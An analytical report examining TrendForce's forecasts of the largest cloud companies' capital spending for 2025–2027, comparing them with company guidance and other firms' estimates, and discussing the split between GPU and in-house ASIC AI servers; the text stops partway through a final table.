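# TrendForce's forecasts of capital spending by the largest cloud companies

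## What TrendForce counts, and its forecast for 2025

On 13 October 2025 the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce forecast that eight of the world's largest cloud companies would together spend more than US$420 billion that year on buildings, servers, power equipment and other long-lived assets. That was 61% more than in 2024, and about as much as they had spent in 2023 and 2024 combined. The forecast appeared in TrendForce's press release *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025).

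Accountants call this kind of spending capital expenditure, or capex. The eight companies are Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in the United States, and Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu in China. TrendForce calls them cloud service providers (CSPs), though the term doesn't fit Meta well because Meta runs its data centres mostly for its own apps. TrendForce added ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in May 2026, so its later totals cover nine companies.

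### The firm and its sources

TrendForce began in Taipei in 2000 as DRAMeXchange, a trading and research site for memory chips. According to TrendForce's *About Us*, it now has more than 200 staff and also covers displays, LEDs, solar power and AI servers, and more than 60% of its clients are among the world's top 500 companies. It makes its money by selling research and consulting, and its free press releases end with the sales department's address.

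Some of the research TrendForce sells covers the same topics as its October forecast. *Global AI Server Trend for 2025* (2025), a seven-page report on the cloud companies' capex and chip plans, came out two and a half weeks before the forecast and cost $2,000. Members can also buy *Server Market Bulletin* (2026), a four-page newsletter published every two weeks.

TrendForce's particular strength is the data it collects first-hand from OEMs (companies such as Dell that sell servers under their own brand), ODMs (contract manufacturers such as Quanta that design and build servers for others) and component suppliers. Its analysts combine this data with published sources. In its catalogue, *Global Hi-Tech Industry Research Report*, the firm cites its own "supply chain survey" for a March 2025 report on packaging capacity at the chipmaker TSMC.

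Contacts like these are useful for counting servers, because manufacturers know about an order long before it appears in the buyer's accounts. They are less useful for estimating capex, because a manufacturer like Quanta doesn't know what Amazon pays for land. For the capex total, TrendForce presumably relies on what the cloud companies announce, and the way it revised the forecast in November 2025 supports this.

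### Capex, leases and financial years

Capex is the amount a company pays for equipment such as servers when it buys them. The company deducts that cost from its profits gradually, over the years it expects to use the equipment. In 2025 Meta paid $69.7 billion for property and equipment, but deducted $18.6 billion in depreciation and amortisation from that year's profit (Meta, 2026).

Guidance is a company's own public forecast of its spending, usually given or revised with quarterly results. In a statement reposted by Earnings Whispers, Meta told investors with its third-quarter results for 2025 to expect capex of $70–72 billion for the year, "including principal payments on finance leases". A finance lease is a long lease that companies account for much like a purchase. Meta repaid $2.5 billion of principal on such leases in 2025 and includes it in the $72.2 billion of capex it announced.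 Meta reasons that it needs the equipment whether it buys or leases it.

Amazon, by contrast, reported $131.8 billion of purchases of property and equipment for 2025 and listed another $2.9 billion, acquired under finance leases, on a separate line. It also publishes a lower figure of $128.3 billion, which subtracts incentives and the proceeds of property sales. These choices change the totals for Meta and Amazon by only a few billion dollars, but the effect would be larger for a company that leases more.

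Microsoft's financial year ends in June, Oracle's in May and Alibaba's in March, so "capex for 2025" can also mean different twelve-month periods unless someone regroups the quarters to match.

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a general-purpose parallel processor that companies use for AI. Nvidia sells most of them, and AMD sells some. An ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) is a chip for a narrow task, and here it means an AI chip that a cloud company designs for itself, such as Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium. An AI server contains chips like these. TrendForce runs a news service that is separate from its research team. TrendForce News' *AI Servers* (2023) gives a broad and a narrow definition of the term. The broad one includes servers with GPUs, ASICs or FPGAs (chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure), and the narrow one includes only servers with at least one GPU.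 TrendForce's estimate of nearly 1.2 million AI servers for 2023 used the broad definition.

### What is in the total

The $420 billion in TrendForce's October release appears to be the companies' entire capex, not just their AI spending, although TrendForce attributes the spending to demand for AI servers. TrendForce lists Amazon as "AWS", its cloud business, but the 2025 figure it uses is the $125 billion that Amazon forecast for the whole company, including warehouses. That is nearly as much as AWS's total sales that year, which were $128.7 billion according to Amazon.

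Capital spending also covers ordinary servers, buildings and networks. In July 2025, TrendForce noted in *Geopolitical Tensions and US Export Restrictions Slightly Temper AI Server Shipment Growth* (2025) that Meta had greatly increased its demand for general-purpose servers as new data centres opened, and that Oracle was buying database servers alongside AI servers. The research firm TechInsights, in *Hyperscaler Quarterly Earnings Takeaways Q3 2025* (2025), put the capex of the large US cloud companies at $121 billion for the third quarter of 2025. About 60% of that went on servers and 40% on data centre and networking equipment.

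TrendForce's *AI Server Market Will Keep Growing Through 2025* (2025), published that January, forecast a value of $298 billion for all AI servers worldwide in 2025. Even if the eight companies had bought every one of them, more than $120 billion of the $420 billion total would have gone to other things. That minimum is rough because AI server sales may have exceeded the January forecast.

"Other things" can still be AI spending, since a building full of AI servers is also AI infrastructure. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025), which counts such buildings, puts the AI share of the five US companies' 2026 capex at roughly 75%. TrendForce's free releases don't include such a split for 2025.

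TrendForce publishes the total, a growth rate and figures for a few of the companies, but not the eight numbers that it adds together. *About Us* describes its methods in three short paragraphs, which cover supply chains and product prices but not capex. The contents list of the $2,000 report has eight headings. Two concern capex intensity, which usually means capex as a share of revenue, and none concerns method. None of the bulletin's four headings concerns method either. Paying clients may learn more, but everyone else has to guess whether TrendForce includes finance leases, whether it regroups Microsoft's quarters into calendar years, what exchange rate it applies to the Chinese companies, and how large an error it expects.

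### Working back from the growth rates

If the $420 billion forecast for 2025 is 61% more than the eight companies spent in 2024, they spent about $261 billion in 2024 (420 ÷ 1.61). If it also equals their combined spending in 2023 and 2024, they spent about $159 billion in 2023.

The 2024 figure looks sound. Amazon reported purchases of $83.0 billion for that year, and Meta reported capex of $39.2 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $52.5 billion, according to *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. These three amounts total about $175 billion, which leaves $86 billion for the other five companies.

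The 2023 figure is much less reliable because it comes from subtraction, and TrendForce wrote only that the sums were "roughly equivalent". If spending in 2023 and 2024 together was within 5% of $420 billion, the 2023 figure could be anywhere from $138 billion to $180 billion.

Within four weeks, TrendForce raised its 2025 growth forecast from 61% to 65% in *CSP CapEx Expected to Exceed US$600 Billion in 2026* (2025), released on 6 November after the large American companies had reported their third-quarter results. It gave no new dollar total for 2025, but 65% growth from $261 billion gives about $430 billion. The same release forecast 40% growth in 2026, to more than $600 billion, which implies a similar 2025 total of about $429 billion.

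TrendForce cited new guidance of $91–93 billion from Google, $70–72 billion from Meta and $125 billion from Amazon, and noted that Microsoft had disclosed no full-year figure. At the midpoints of the ranges, Google, Meta and Amazon account for $288 billion, or two thirds of the implied total. The extra $10 billion looks much more like an update to match company announcements than a response to new information from factories.

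### How the forecast turned out

TrendForce has not published a final 2025 total in its free releases, but its forecast of 25 February 2026 implies one. *Combined CapEx of Top Eight CSPs to Exceed $710 Billion in 2026* (2026) forecasts that the same eight companies will spend more than $710 billion in 2026, about 61% more than in 2025. Dividing $710 billion by 1.61 gives about $441 billion for 2025. The October forecast for growth in 2025 was also 61%, by coincidence.

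By that measure, the October forecast was $21 billion, or about 5%, too low, and the November revision was between 2% and 3% too low. The growth forecast was less accurate. Spending rose 69%, from $261 billion to $441 billion, while TrendForce had forecast 61%. TrendForce was correct that spending would "surpass" $420 billion, but a forecast that gives only a minimum is easy to get right.

The $441 billion is itself a TrendForce number, so it needs checking against what the companies reported.

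| US$ billion | 2024 | Guidance for 2025 that TrendForce cited in November | 2025 outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 83.0 | 125 | 131.8 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 52.5 | 91–93 | about 91.4 (implied) |
| Meta | 39.2 | 70–72 | 72.2 |
| Microsoft | – | none | about 83 (implied) |

The 2025 outcomes for Amazon and Meta come from the companies' own accounts. Alphabet's follows from the February release, in which TrendForce put the company's 2026 capex at $178.3 billion, up 95%. Barchart's *Alphabet Beats On Earnings, Announces Big A.I. Spending Increase* supports this, reporting that $185 billion would be more than double the 2025 figure, which must therefore have been below $92.5 billion. Microsoft's outcome is the least certain of the four because it comes from TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx of Top Nine* (2026), which describes $190 billion as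 growth of "approximately 130%", and TrendForce does not specify which twelve months it is comparing.

The four outcomes add up to about $378 billion. That leaves $63 billion of the $441 billion total for Oracle, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, and TrendForce gave no dollar figure for any of them in its releases from October 2025 to May 2026. None of this contradicts the total, but only Amazon's and Meta's numbers are fully independent of TrendForce, and they make up less than half of it.

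Even for Meta, TrendForce's figure does not exactly match the company's accounts. TrendForce forecast that Meta would spend $124.5 billion in 2026, up 77%, which implies $70.3 billion for 2025. Meta's accounts show $72.2 billion with lease payments and $69.7 billion without.

There is a larger discrepancy with the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog. Its forecast for 2026 (more than $600 billion, up 36%) implies $441 billion for 2025 for the five US companies alone, while TrendForce reaches the same total only by including three Chinese companies. Different treatment of leases or financial years could explain the gap, but neither publisher gives enough detail to confirm this. The disagreement over what to count is therefore at least as large as a 5% error.

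At the time of the 13 October forecast, less than a quarter of the year remained, but most of the companies had published accounts only up to June, and spending was still accelerating. Amazon and Meta each did about 30% of their 2025 spending in the last three months of the year. The October forecast's error was much larger than 5% of the spending that had not yet been reported.

A forecast from early in the year would have been a tougher test, but TrendForce's free releases on AI servers from January, February and July 2025 give no capex total. The closest is the February release, *AI Server Growth in 2025 Faces Uncertainties* (2025), whose most probable scenario assumed growth of more than 30% in capex at Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google, based on their recent announcements. Amazon's capex went on to grow by 59%, Alphabet's by about 74% and Meta's by 84%.

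The companies also underestimated their own spending. *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise* lists their February 2025 guidance as $75 billion for Alphabet and $65 billion for Meta. Alphabet spent about $16 billion more than that, and Meta $7 billion more. A forecast made by adding up company guidance in February would have been much less accurate than TrendForce's October forecast.

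## The split between Nvidia GPUs and in-house chips

TrendForce expects servers with GPUs to make up about 70% of the AI servers shipped in 2026, and servers with ASICs about 28%. These shares can't be used to divide the capex totals between the two, because GPU and ASIC servers cost different amounts and not all capex goes on AI servers.

TrendForce has published no split of capex between GPUs and ASICs. *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) puts memory chips at 47% of the cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027, but GPU servers and ASIC servers both contain a lot of memory, so these figures don't show how much goes to each. TrendForce's paid products don't appear to include a split by chip type either. *2025年第四季AI伺服器產業數據* (2025), a quarterly spreadsheet on AI servers, has sheets that sort servers by chip, but the market's value is on a separate sheet. The contents list of *AI Server Industry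 Analysis-2Q26* (2026), a 16-page report from July, includes a breakdown of shipments by chip category but no breakdown of dollars.

### Shares of AI servers

TrendForce's *Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026* (2026), released on 20 January, forecasts that GPU servers will make up 69.7% of AI server shipments worldwide in 2026 and ASIC servers 27.8%. That leaves 2.5% for everything else, presumably FPGAs. In March, TrendForce's *NVIDIA Expands Product Portfolio to Address AI Training and Inference* (2026) repeated the 27.8% figure and forecast that the ASIC share would reach nearly 40% by 2030. The July report puts total shipments for 2026 at almost 2.8 million AI servers, so the January shares would mean roughly 1.95 million GPU servers and 780,000 ASIC servers.

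The 69.7% includes servers with AMD's GPUs, so it is not Nvidia's share. TrendForce's *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth* (2025) gives a coincidentally similar figure, about 70%, for Nvidia's share of the AI chip market in 2025.

"In-house" is also a loose description of the ASIC group, because Google increasingly sells its TPUs to outside customers such as the AI company Anthropic. Huawei and Cambricon make AI chips in China but are not among TrendForce's nine cloud companies, and TrendForce doesn't say in these releases which group their chips belong to.

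According to TrendForce, 27.8% would be the highest ASIC share since 2023. I-Connect007's *Global AI Server Shipments Forecasted to Increase 40% in 2023* reported that TrendForce put Nvidia at 60–70% of the AI server market that year and the cloud companies' own ASICs at over 20%. By TrendForce's numbers, the split has moved only modestly in three years, while the number of AI servers has more than doubled.

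The split varies widely between companies. In its February 2026 forecast, TrendForce expected TPUs to account for nearly 78% of the AI servers shipped to Google that year. Google was the only cloud company with more ASIC servers than GPU servers. At Amazon, GPUs made up nearly 60%, and at Meta over 80%.

TrendForce gave no shares for the other companies. Microsoft was still buying Nvidia's rack-scale systems (whole cabinets of connected GPUs), but it had also introduced its own chip, Maia 200, for inference (running trained models). Oracle was buying GPU racks for data centres tied to OpenAI and the Stargate project, and TrendForce mentioned no Oracle chip.

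In China, Tencent bought Nvidia GPUs and worked on ASICs with local partners. Alibaba was designing chips through its subsidiary T-Head, and Baidu planned its next generation of Kunlun chips for after 2026. TrendForce estimated that ByteDance would spend more than half of its 2026 investment on AI chips. This is the closest TrendForce comes to dividing spending between Nvidia and in-house chips, but the estimate combines Nvidia's H200, if US and Chinese rules allow its sale, with domestic chips such as Cambricon's.

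### Which chip plans slipped

TrendForce described the American companies' chip programmes in October 2025, February 2026 and on 3 August 2026, the last of these in *AI Server Shipments Forecast Raised to Nearly 31% YoY in 2026* (2026).

| Chip | October 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google TPU | Shipments to grow over 40% in 2026 | Move to version 8 during 2026 | Next generation to ramp up in second half; rapid growth in 2027 |
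| Amazon Trainium | Shipments to grow about 20% in 2026; version 3 in mass production early in the year | Version 3 to ramp up from second quarter, perhaps mostly in second half | Next generation to ramp up in second half; more growth in 2027 |
| Meta MTIA | Shipments to double in 2026, with launch of version 3 | Tuning problems may keep shipments below plan | Much faster deployment in 2027 |
| Microsoft Maia | Version 2 in mass production in first half of 2026; version 3 late | Maia 200 now out | No update |

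Meta's in-house chip programme slipped most clearly. In October, TrendForce expected shipments of Meta's MTIA chips to double in 2026. By February, TrendForce's supply chain sources were reporting trouble getting the software and hardware to work well together, and in August TrendForce expected Meta to rely mainly on Nvidia and AMD for the rest of the year.

Trainium 3 also looks a quarter or two late. On 30 June, a reporter at DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news and research company, wrote that the chip was moving into mass production along with new products from Google, Nvidia and AMD (Lee, 2026, *New GPU and ASIC platforms to drive stronger server shipments in 2H26*). Some of the apparent delay could be a difference in wording, since a chip can be in mass production for some time before servers ship in volume.

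By October, Microsoft had postponed Maia v3 because of design changes. Maia 200 is presumably the chip TrendForce had called Maia v2. If so, it arrived roughly on schedule. The TPU shows no sign of delay.

TrendForce noted in July that AMD had cut its estimates because its MI450 GPU was also ramping up late, while Nvidia had raised its target for high-end GPUs. The delays and Nvidia's higher target make the forecast ASIC share of 27.8% for 2026 uncertain. Fewer MTIA and Trainium servers would lower the share unless Google made up the difference, and stronger Nvidia sales would lower it further. TrendForce raised its forecast for total AI server shipments in August but gave no new split between GPUs and ASICs.

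### Did TrendForce expect ASICs to overtake GPUs in 2026?

On 30 October 2025, TrendForce wrote that in 2026 "ASIC shipments are expected to surpass those of GPUs". Less than three months later, it forecast five GPU servers for every two ASIC servers.

The October sentence was probably about growth rates. Three weeks earlier, TrendForce's *ASIC Set to Outpace GPU?* (2025) had forecast that shipments of servers with the cloud companies' ASICs would grow by 44.6% in 2026, "significantly surpassing GPUs at 16.1%". Without the word "growth", that forecast would read much like the sentence of 30 October. TrendForce also publishes in Chinese, so the word may have been lost in translation. The January release also had ASIC servers growing faster than GPU servers.

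ASIC shipments are unlikely to overtake GPU shipments in 2026, even if they grow 44.6% and GPU shipments grow 16.1%. To do so, they would need to have been at least 80% of GPU shipments in 2025 (1.161 ÷ 1.446). TrendForce put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at about 70% that year, which left at most 30% for ASICs, or 43% of Nvidia's level. Chip market share is not the same as server shipments, but the gap is too wide for that difference to matter much.

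TrendForce could instead have meant chips, in which case GPUs could still be the majority in servers if each ASIC server held many more chips than a GPU server. This seems less likely, because two other firms that count chips, DIGITIMES and Counterpoint Research, put the crossover in 2027 and 2028. The October sentence is therefore poor evidence that TrendForce ever expected ASICs to outsell GPUs in 2026.

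### From servers to dollars

Suppose a company buys 70 GPU servers at $200,000 each and 28 ASIC servers at $100,000 each (both prices are invented). It would spend $14 million on GPU servers and $2.8 million on ASIC servers, so ASIC servers would be 29% of the servers but only 17% of the spending. If the prices were reversed, ASIC servers would be 44% of the spending.

The real market is probably closer to the first case. Lee and Kuo reported in *Google TPU stays strong, Inventec confident for 2026 server outlook* that ASIC servers have lower unit prices than Nvidia's GPU servers.

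The research firm IDC does publish server revenue by type of chip. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, GPU servers brought in $87.4 billion worldwide and "other accelerated" servers, a category that combines ASICs and FPGAs, brought in $27.5 billion. Other accelerated servers made up about 24% of the combined revenue. IDC's growth rates (237.6% for other accelerated servers and 28.1% for GPU servers) imply that their share was about 11% a year earlier.

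In TrendForce's January forecast, servers that use ASICs or other non-GPU chips make up about 30% of AI servers. If they account for 24% of the revenue, their average price is a little over 70% of that of a GPU server.

That estimate is rough because it compares one quarter's revenue with a forecast for a whole year. The two firms seem to count GPU servers in similar ways, though. IDC's average price of about $170,200 implies about 514,000 GPU servers in the quarter, or about 2.05 million a year, close to the 1.95 million implied by TrendForce's figures. A bigger problem is that IDC measures what server vendors charge. If Google supplies its own TPUs to the factory that assembles its servers, the factory's price may not include them, and 24% would be too low as a share of what the cloud companies spend.

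IDC's data also show that shipments and revenue can move in opposite directions. Shipments of GPU servers fell 10.8% from a year earlier, but revenue from them rose 28.1% because the average price went up 43.6%. Vendors blamed memory prices and the rationing of components.

### Forecasts from other firms

DIGITIMES also expected ASIC servers to grow faster than GPU servers in 2026, but it expected much more growth in both than TrendForce did. Lee and Kuo reported its forecasts as 64.2% for ASIC servers and 43.8% for GPU servers, compared with TrendForce's 44.6% and 16.1%.

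The most recent forecast of chip shipments is DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (October 2026). It puts ASICs at 15.3 million of the 26.0 million high-end AI chips shipped in 2027, or 59%, which would make 2027 the first year that ASICs outnumber GPUs. The forecast's growth rates imply that ASICs already make up about 46% of these chips in 2026, far above TrendForce's figure of 28% of servers.

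Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (January 2026) forecast that ASIC shipments would overtake GPU shipments in 2028 and pass 15 million that year. DIGITIMES now expects ASIC shipments to pass 15 million in 2027.

| Forecast | Published | What it counts | ASIC position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TrendForce | January 2026 | AI servers | 27.8% in 2026 |
| TrendForce | March 2026 | AI servers | Nearly 40% by 2030 |
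| Counterpoint Research | January 2026 | Chips | Ahead of GPUs in 2028 |
| DIGITIMES | October 2026 | High-end chips | 59% in 2027 |

DIGITIMES's *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台 Google TPU伺服器佔比將破4成 超越NVIDIA* (2026), published on 30 November, forecasts that 4.65 million AI servers will ship in 2027 and that more than 40% of them will use Google's TPUs, putting Google ahead of Nvidia. This is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's March forecast, which gave all ASICs together a share of nearly 40% by 2030. TrendForce's figure now looks too low, given how fast IDC's "other accelerated" revenue is growing, though some of the gap must come from different ways of counting.

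In DIGITIMES's figures, whether Nvidia or Google leads depends on whether you count chips or servers. Its October chip forecast for 2027 puts Nvidia ahead, with 35.1% to Google's 30.9%. Google leads in servers because each TPU server holds fewer chips. Its eight million TPUs go into about 1.9 million servers, or roughly four per server, while Nvidia's 9.1 million chips go into fewer servers. Nvidia's server count also depends heavily on whether an analyst counts a GB300 rack, which contains 72 GPUs, as one server or counts each machine inside it.

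Forecasters also disagree on the total number of AI servers. *AI computing power propels tech sector to US$30 trillion* (Lee, 2026) reports that Taiwan's Market Intelligence & Consulting Institute forecasts 5.4 million for 2027, up 17.8%. That implies about 4.6 million in 2026, compared with TrendForce's 2.8 million. A 28% share in one firm's count may therefore be quite different in another's.

The firms' forecasts for Google are much closer. Counterpoint Research expects Google to account for 52% of ASIC shipments among the ten largest players in 2027, and DIGITIMES's figures also work out to 52%. For 2026, DIGITIMES originally forecast 3.3 million TPUs, compared with 1.5 million chips for Amazon, 600,000 for Meta and 330,000 for Microsoft. Its October report implies 3.4 million TPUs for 2026, so Google seems to be on plan. Forecasts of the ASIC share therefore depend largely on Google,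 and the delays at Meta have a limited effect on them.

Even if ASICs outnumber GPUs in 2027, they may still bring in less money. AAP's *Strong Momentum expected for Data Center AI Chip Packaging in 2025-2030* describes a DIGITIMES forecast that GPUs will keep the larger share of revenue from AI chip packaging (the assembly of separate pieces of silicon into one finished chip) through 2030, despite slower growth in shipments. Each new GPU contains more pieces of silicon, so it costs more to make.

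## The 2026 forecast set against company guidance

Between October 2025 and October 2026, TrendForce raised its forecast of the cloud companies' 2026 capital spending from $520 billion to $957 billion. Most of the increase followed the companies' own announcements, but TrendForce added the last $70 billion after early August, while guidance from the four biggest spenders hardly changed.

| Date of forecast | Companies | 2026 total (US$ billion) | Growth in 2026 | 2027 total (US$ billion) |
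| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 October 2025 | 8 | over 520 | 24% | – |
| 6 November 2025 | 8 | over 600 | 40% | – |
| 25 February 2026 | 8 | over 710 | 61% | – |
| 6 May 2026 | 9 | about 830 | 79% | – |
| 3 August 2026 | 9 | over 886.7 | about 90% | about 1,300 |
| Late August 2026 | not listed | about 920 (implied) | 98% | about 1,380 (implied) |
| 14 October 2026 | 9 | over 957 | 106% | about 1,531 |

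The October 2026 figures come from Chinese press reports of TrendForce's release. 金融界's *TrendForce：预计2026年全球CSP资本支出总额逾9570亿美元 明年续增60%* (2026) gives the 2026 total and the growth rates, and 东方财富网's *TrendForce：九大云服务供应商 2027 年资本支出总额有望突破 1.5 万亿美元* (2026) gives the exact total for 2027. Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) reported TrendForce's late August growth rates but no dollar totals. The dollar figures in that row assume TrendForce meant the same nine companies, which spent about $465 billion in 2025 according to its other forecasts.

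The October forecast appears to be TrendForce's latest as of early December 2026. If so, TrendForce has not updated its total since the companies reported their third-quarter results, although it did make such an update in November 2025.

### The addition of ByteDance

TrendForce added ByteDance to its total in May, so the growth forecasts of 61% and 79% cover different groups of companies. The May forecast implies that the nine companies spent $464 billion in 2025, compared with $441 billion for the original eight. The difference of about $23 billion is presumably ByteDance's 2025 capex, though rounding could change it by a few billion.

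Including ByteDance makes little difference to the growth rate. If its 2026 spending is between one and two times its 2025 spending, the May forecast for the original eight companies is $784–807 billion, or growth of 78–83%. ByteDance has a larger effect on the dollar total, because only $74–97 billion of the $120 billion that TrendForce added to its forecast in May was for the original eight.

ByteDance is the only company for which TrendForce can't copy guidance. TrendForce noted in February that ByteDance had not published detailed spending plans for 2026.

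### Does TrendForce lead or follow?

TrendForce made its first two forecasts for 2026 before the big American companies gave their guidance for the year, and both were far too low. In *Follow the CAPEX*, a quarterly tally of the companies' results, Fitzgerald (2026) puts the combined guidance of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft at the start of 2026 at more than $640 billion, including his own estimate for Microsoft. That total was higher than TrendForce's forecasts for eight companies.

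TrendForce did better on Meta. In November 2025 it wrote that Meta aimed to spend $118 billion in 2026, and two months later Meta gave guidance of $115–135 billion.

The next three revisions came soon after quarterly results. In May, TrendForce said it raised the total because the companies had raised their guidance. The August forecast came five days after Microsoft reported.

| US$ billion, for 2026 | Guidance, January | TrendForce, February | TrendForce, May | Guidance, July | Guidance, October |
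| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 200 | – | over 230 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 178.3 | 180–190 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 124.5 | 125–145 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140+ (Fitzgerald's estimate) | – | 190 | 175 | 170 |

TrendForce's February figures for Alphabet and Meta are within $2 billion of the midpoints of the companies' guidance ranges. In May, TrendForce repeated the companies' new ranges. If it had independent evidence about either company, that evidence made almost no difference to the forecast.

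Microsoft's April forecast of $190 billion probably explains much of the May increase. Assuming Amazon's guidance of $200 billion, TrendForce's February total left about $207 billion for Microsoft, Oracle, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. If Microsoft's share had been $140 billion, the other four would have had $67 billion, barely more than the $63 billion they seem to have spent in 2025. TrendForce had probably allowed less than $140 billion for Microsoft, so the company's forecast would account for at least $50 billion of the increase.

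Amazon looks like the exception, because in May TrendForce expected it to spend more than $230 billion, well above the company's guidance of $200 billion at the start of the year and also above its guidance of $220 billion since July. But TrendForce described this as growth of "over 50%". Amazon spent $131.8 billion in 2025, so growth of just over 50% would bring spending to $200 billion, while $230 billion would be an increase of about 75%. TrendForce's growth rates for Alphabet and Meta closely match their guidance, so the $230 billion may be a mistake or may include spending that the growth rate leaves out.

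The total supports the same conclusion. If Amazon spent $230 billion and the other three spent the amounts in their guidance, only about $90 billion of TrendForce's $830 billion would be left for Oracle and the four Chinese companies. That would be almost no growth, since by TrendForce's figures those five spent about $87 billion in 2025. TrendForce is unlikely to have expected this, because in August it forecast growth of more than 80% for the Chinese four.

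So up to early August there is no clear case of TrendForce anticipating a large change in guidance. The October revision is the first that is big and early enough to test whether TrendForce can anticipate one.

### What Microsoft's guidance covers

Microsoft has given three figures for its 2026 capex since April, but only the change from the second to the third reflects a change in its spending.

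On its earnings call of 29 April, Microsoft (2026) forecast roughly $190 billion in capital spending for calendar year 2026, including about $25 billion for higher component prices. The forecast covers the same twelve months as TrendForce's total, even though Microsoft's financial year ends in June. It includes finance leases, and Microsoft records the full value of each lease in the quarter when it begins.

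On 29 July, Microsoft (2026) reduced the forecast to about $175 billion without changing its investment plans. It had decided that its data centres and offices would last 25 years instead of 15. Companies generally treat a lease as a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's life. A 15-year lease covers the whole life of a building that lasts 15 years, but only 60% if the building lasts 25. More of Microsoft's future leases will therefore be operating leases, which it leaves out of capex.

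金融界's *微软破局“AI烧钱恐慌”！Q4业绩全线超预期* (2026) reported that Microsoft had cut its capex forecast for fiscal 2027 from $190 billion to $175 billion. But the forecast was for calendar 2026, and Microsoft had not cut its planned investment.

The reduction to $170 billion on 28 October reflected an actual shortfall in spending. According to Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter and blamed delays in deliveries of third-party capacity. In July it had expected to spend more than $50 billion. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the call, reports that the delayed contracts have moved to January to June 2027, the second half of Microsoft's financial year. At least some of the delayed spending will therefore count towards the 2027 total.

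Spending is rising so fast that totals for a financial year and a calendar year can differ greatly. Judging by its quarterly figures, Microsoft spent about $140 billion or a little more in the financial year to June 2026, up to $30 billion less than it expects to spend in calendar 2026.

TrendForce also seems to have mixed two measures of Microsoft's capex. Its May growth rate implies $83 billion for 2025, which is much too low if finance leases are included. Fitzgerald's growth rates imply about $35 billion for the third quarter of 2025. Microsoft reported $31.9 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and called it a decrease, so the fourth quarter of 2025 was higher than that. A full-year total of $83 billion would leave less than $17 billion for the first half.

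The $83 billion is much closer to Microsoft's cash payments. 凤凰网's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026) reports that Microsoft's cash capex more than doubled to $39.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it was below $20 billion a year earlier. Four quarters at about that level come close to $83 billion. TrendForce therefore appears to have compared a 2026 forecast that includes finance leases with a 2025 figure that excludes them.

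If TrendForce's total for 2025 uses the same $83 billion, its growth rates for the whole group are too high. Microsoft's 2025 capex with leases was probably more than $100 billion. Adding $20 billion to the 2025 total for the nine companies would lower the October growth forecast from 106% to 97%. The addition would also explain much of the gap between TrendForce's 2025 total and the one from the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog.

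### The extra $70 billion

By Fitzgerald's count, the combined 2026 guidance of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft was $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in late October. Meta raised the low end of its range by $5 billion, Microsoft lowered its guidance by $5 billion, and Amazon and Alphabet left theirs unchanged. Over nearly the same period, TrendForce's total rose from $886.7 billion to $957 billion.

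If those four companies spend what they have forecast, TrendForce's August total left about $154 billion for Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, and its October total leaves about $227 billion. To account for the difference, those five would need to have raised their plans by nearly half in ten weeks.

The August release allows a rough split of the $154 billion, because TrendForce put the five North American companies at nearly 90% of the total, or just under $798 billion. Subtracting the guidance of the other four leaves up to $65 billion for Oracle, and the Chinese companies account for at least $89 billion. To account for the whole increase alone, Oracle would have to spend at least double what TrendForce assumed in August, or the Chinese companies would have to spend roughly three times as much as in 2025.

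Some increase from Oracle, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu is plausible, because they usually report results between early August and mid-October and TrendForce may have learned something new. But the press reports of the October release mention no jump of this size, and TrendForce has published no dollar figure for any of the four.

Different definitions could explain more of the gap between TrendForce's total and the guidance. TrendForce may still count Microsoft at $190 billion, which would add $20 billion to the current guidance. It may also include Amazon's finance leases, which Amazon's guidance of about $220 billion in "cash CapEx" leaves out. However, a definition can't explain a rise between August and October if it stayed the same over that period.

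In July, the financial data company FactSet put the big cloud companies' 2026 capex near $800 billion, including finance leases and customer prepayments, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026). That is $55–80 billion more than the four companies' guidance at the time, and almost exactly what TrendForce expected in August from the five North American companies. EconoTimes doesn't list the companies FactSet counted, so the gap between FactSet's estimate and the guidance could come from the broader definition of capex or from the inclusion of Oracle.

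TrendForce most likely added the $70 billion because it raised its assumptions about component prices. About half of the increase was already in the late-August forecast, which TrendForce published as part of its research on memory prices. Memory is the firm's oldest speciality, and it may well know more about it than the companies' guidance shows. In October it also cited server prices and prepayments to suppliers, but as reasons for raising its forecast growth rate for 2027.

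Two weeks later, all four companies had reported, and the midpoint of their combined guidance had fallen by $2.5 billion. Their reports therefore gave no early sign that TrendForce was ahead of the companies this time.

### What the fourth quarter must bring

The four companies spent just over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which Fitzgerald calculates was 84% more than a year earlier. Their total for the first nine months was over $515 billion. To meet their guidance they need to spend another $205–225 billion in the fourth quarter, about the same as in the third.

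| US$ billion | January–September 2026 | Third quarter | Guidance for 2026 | Left for the fourth quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | about 179 | 78.7 | 220 | 41 |
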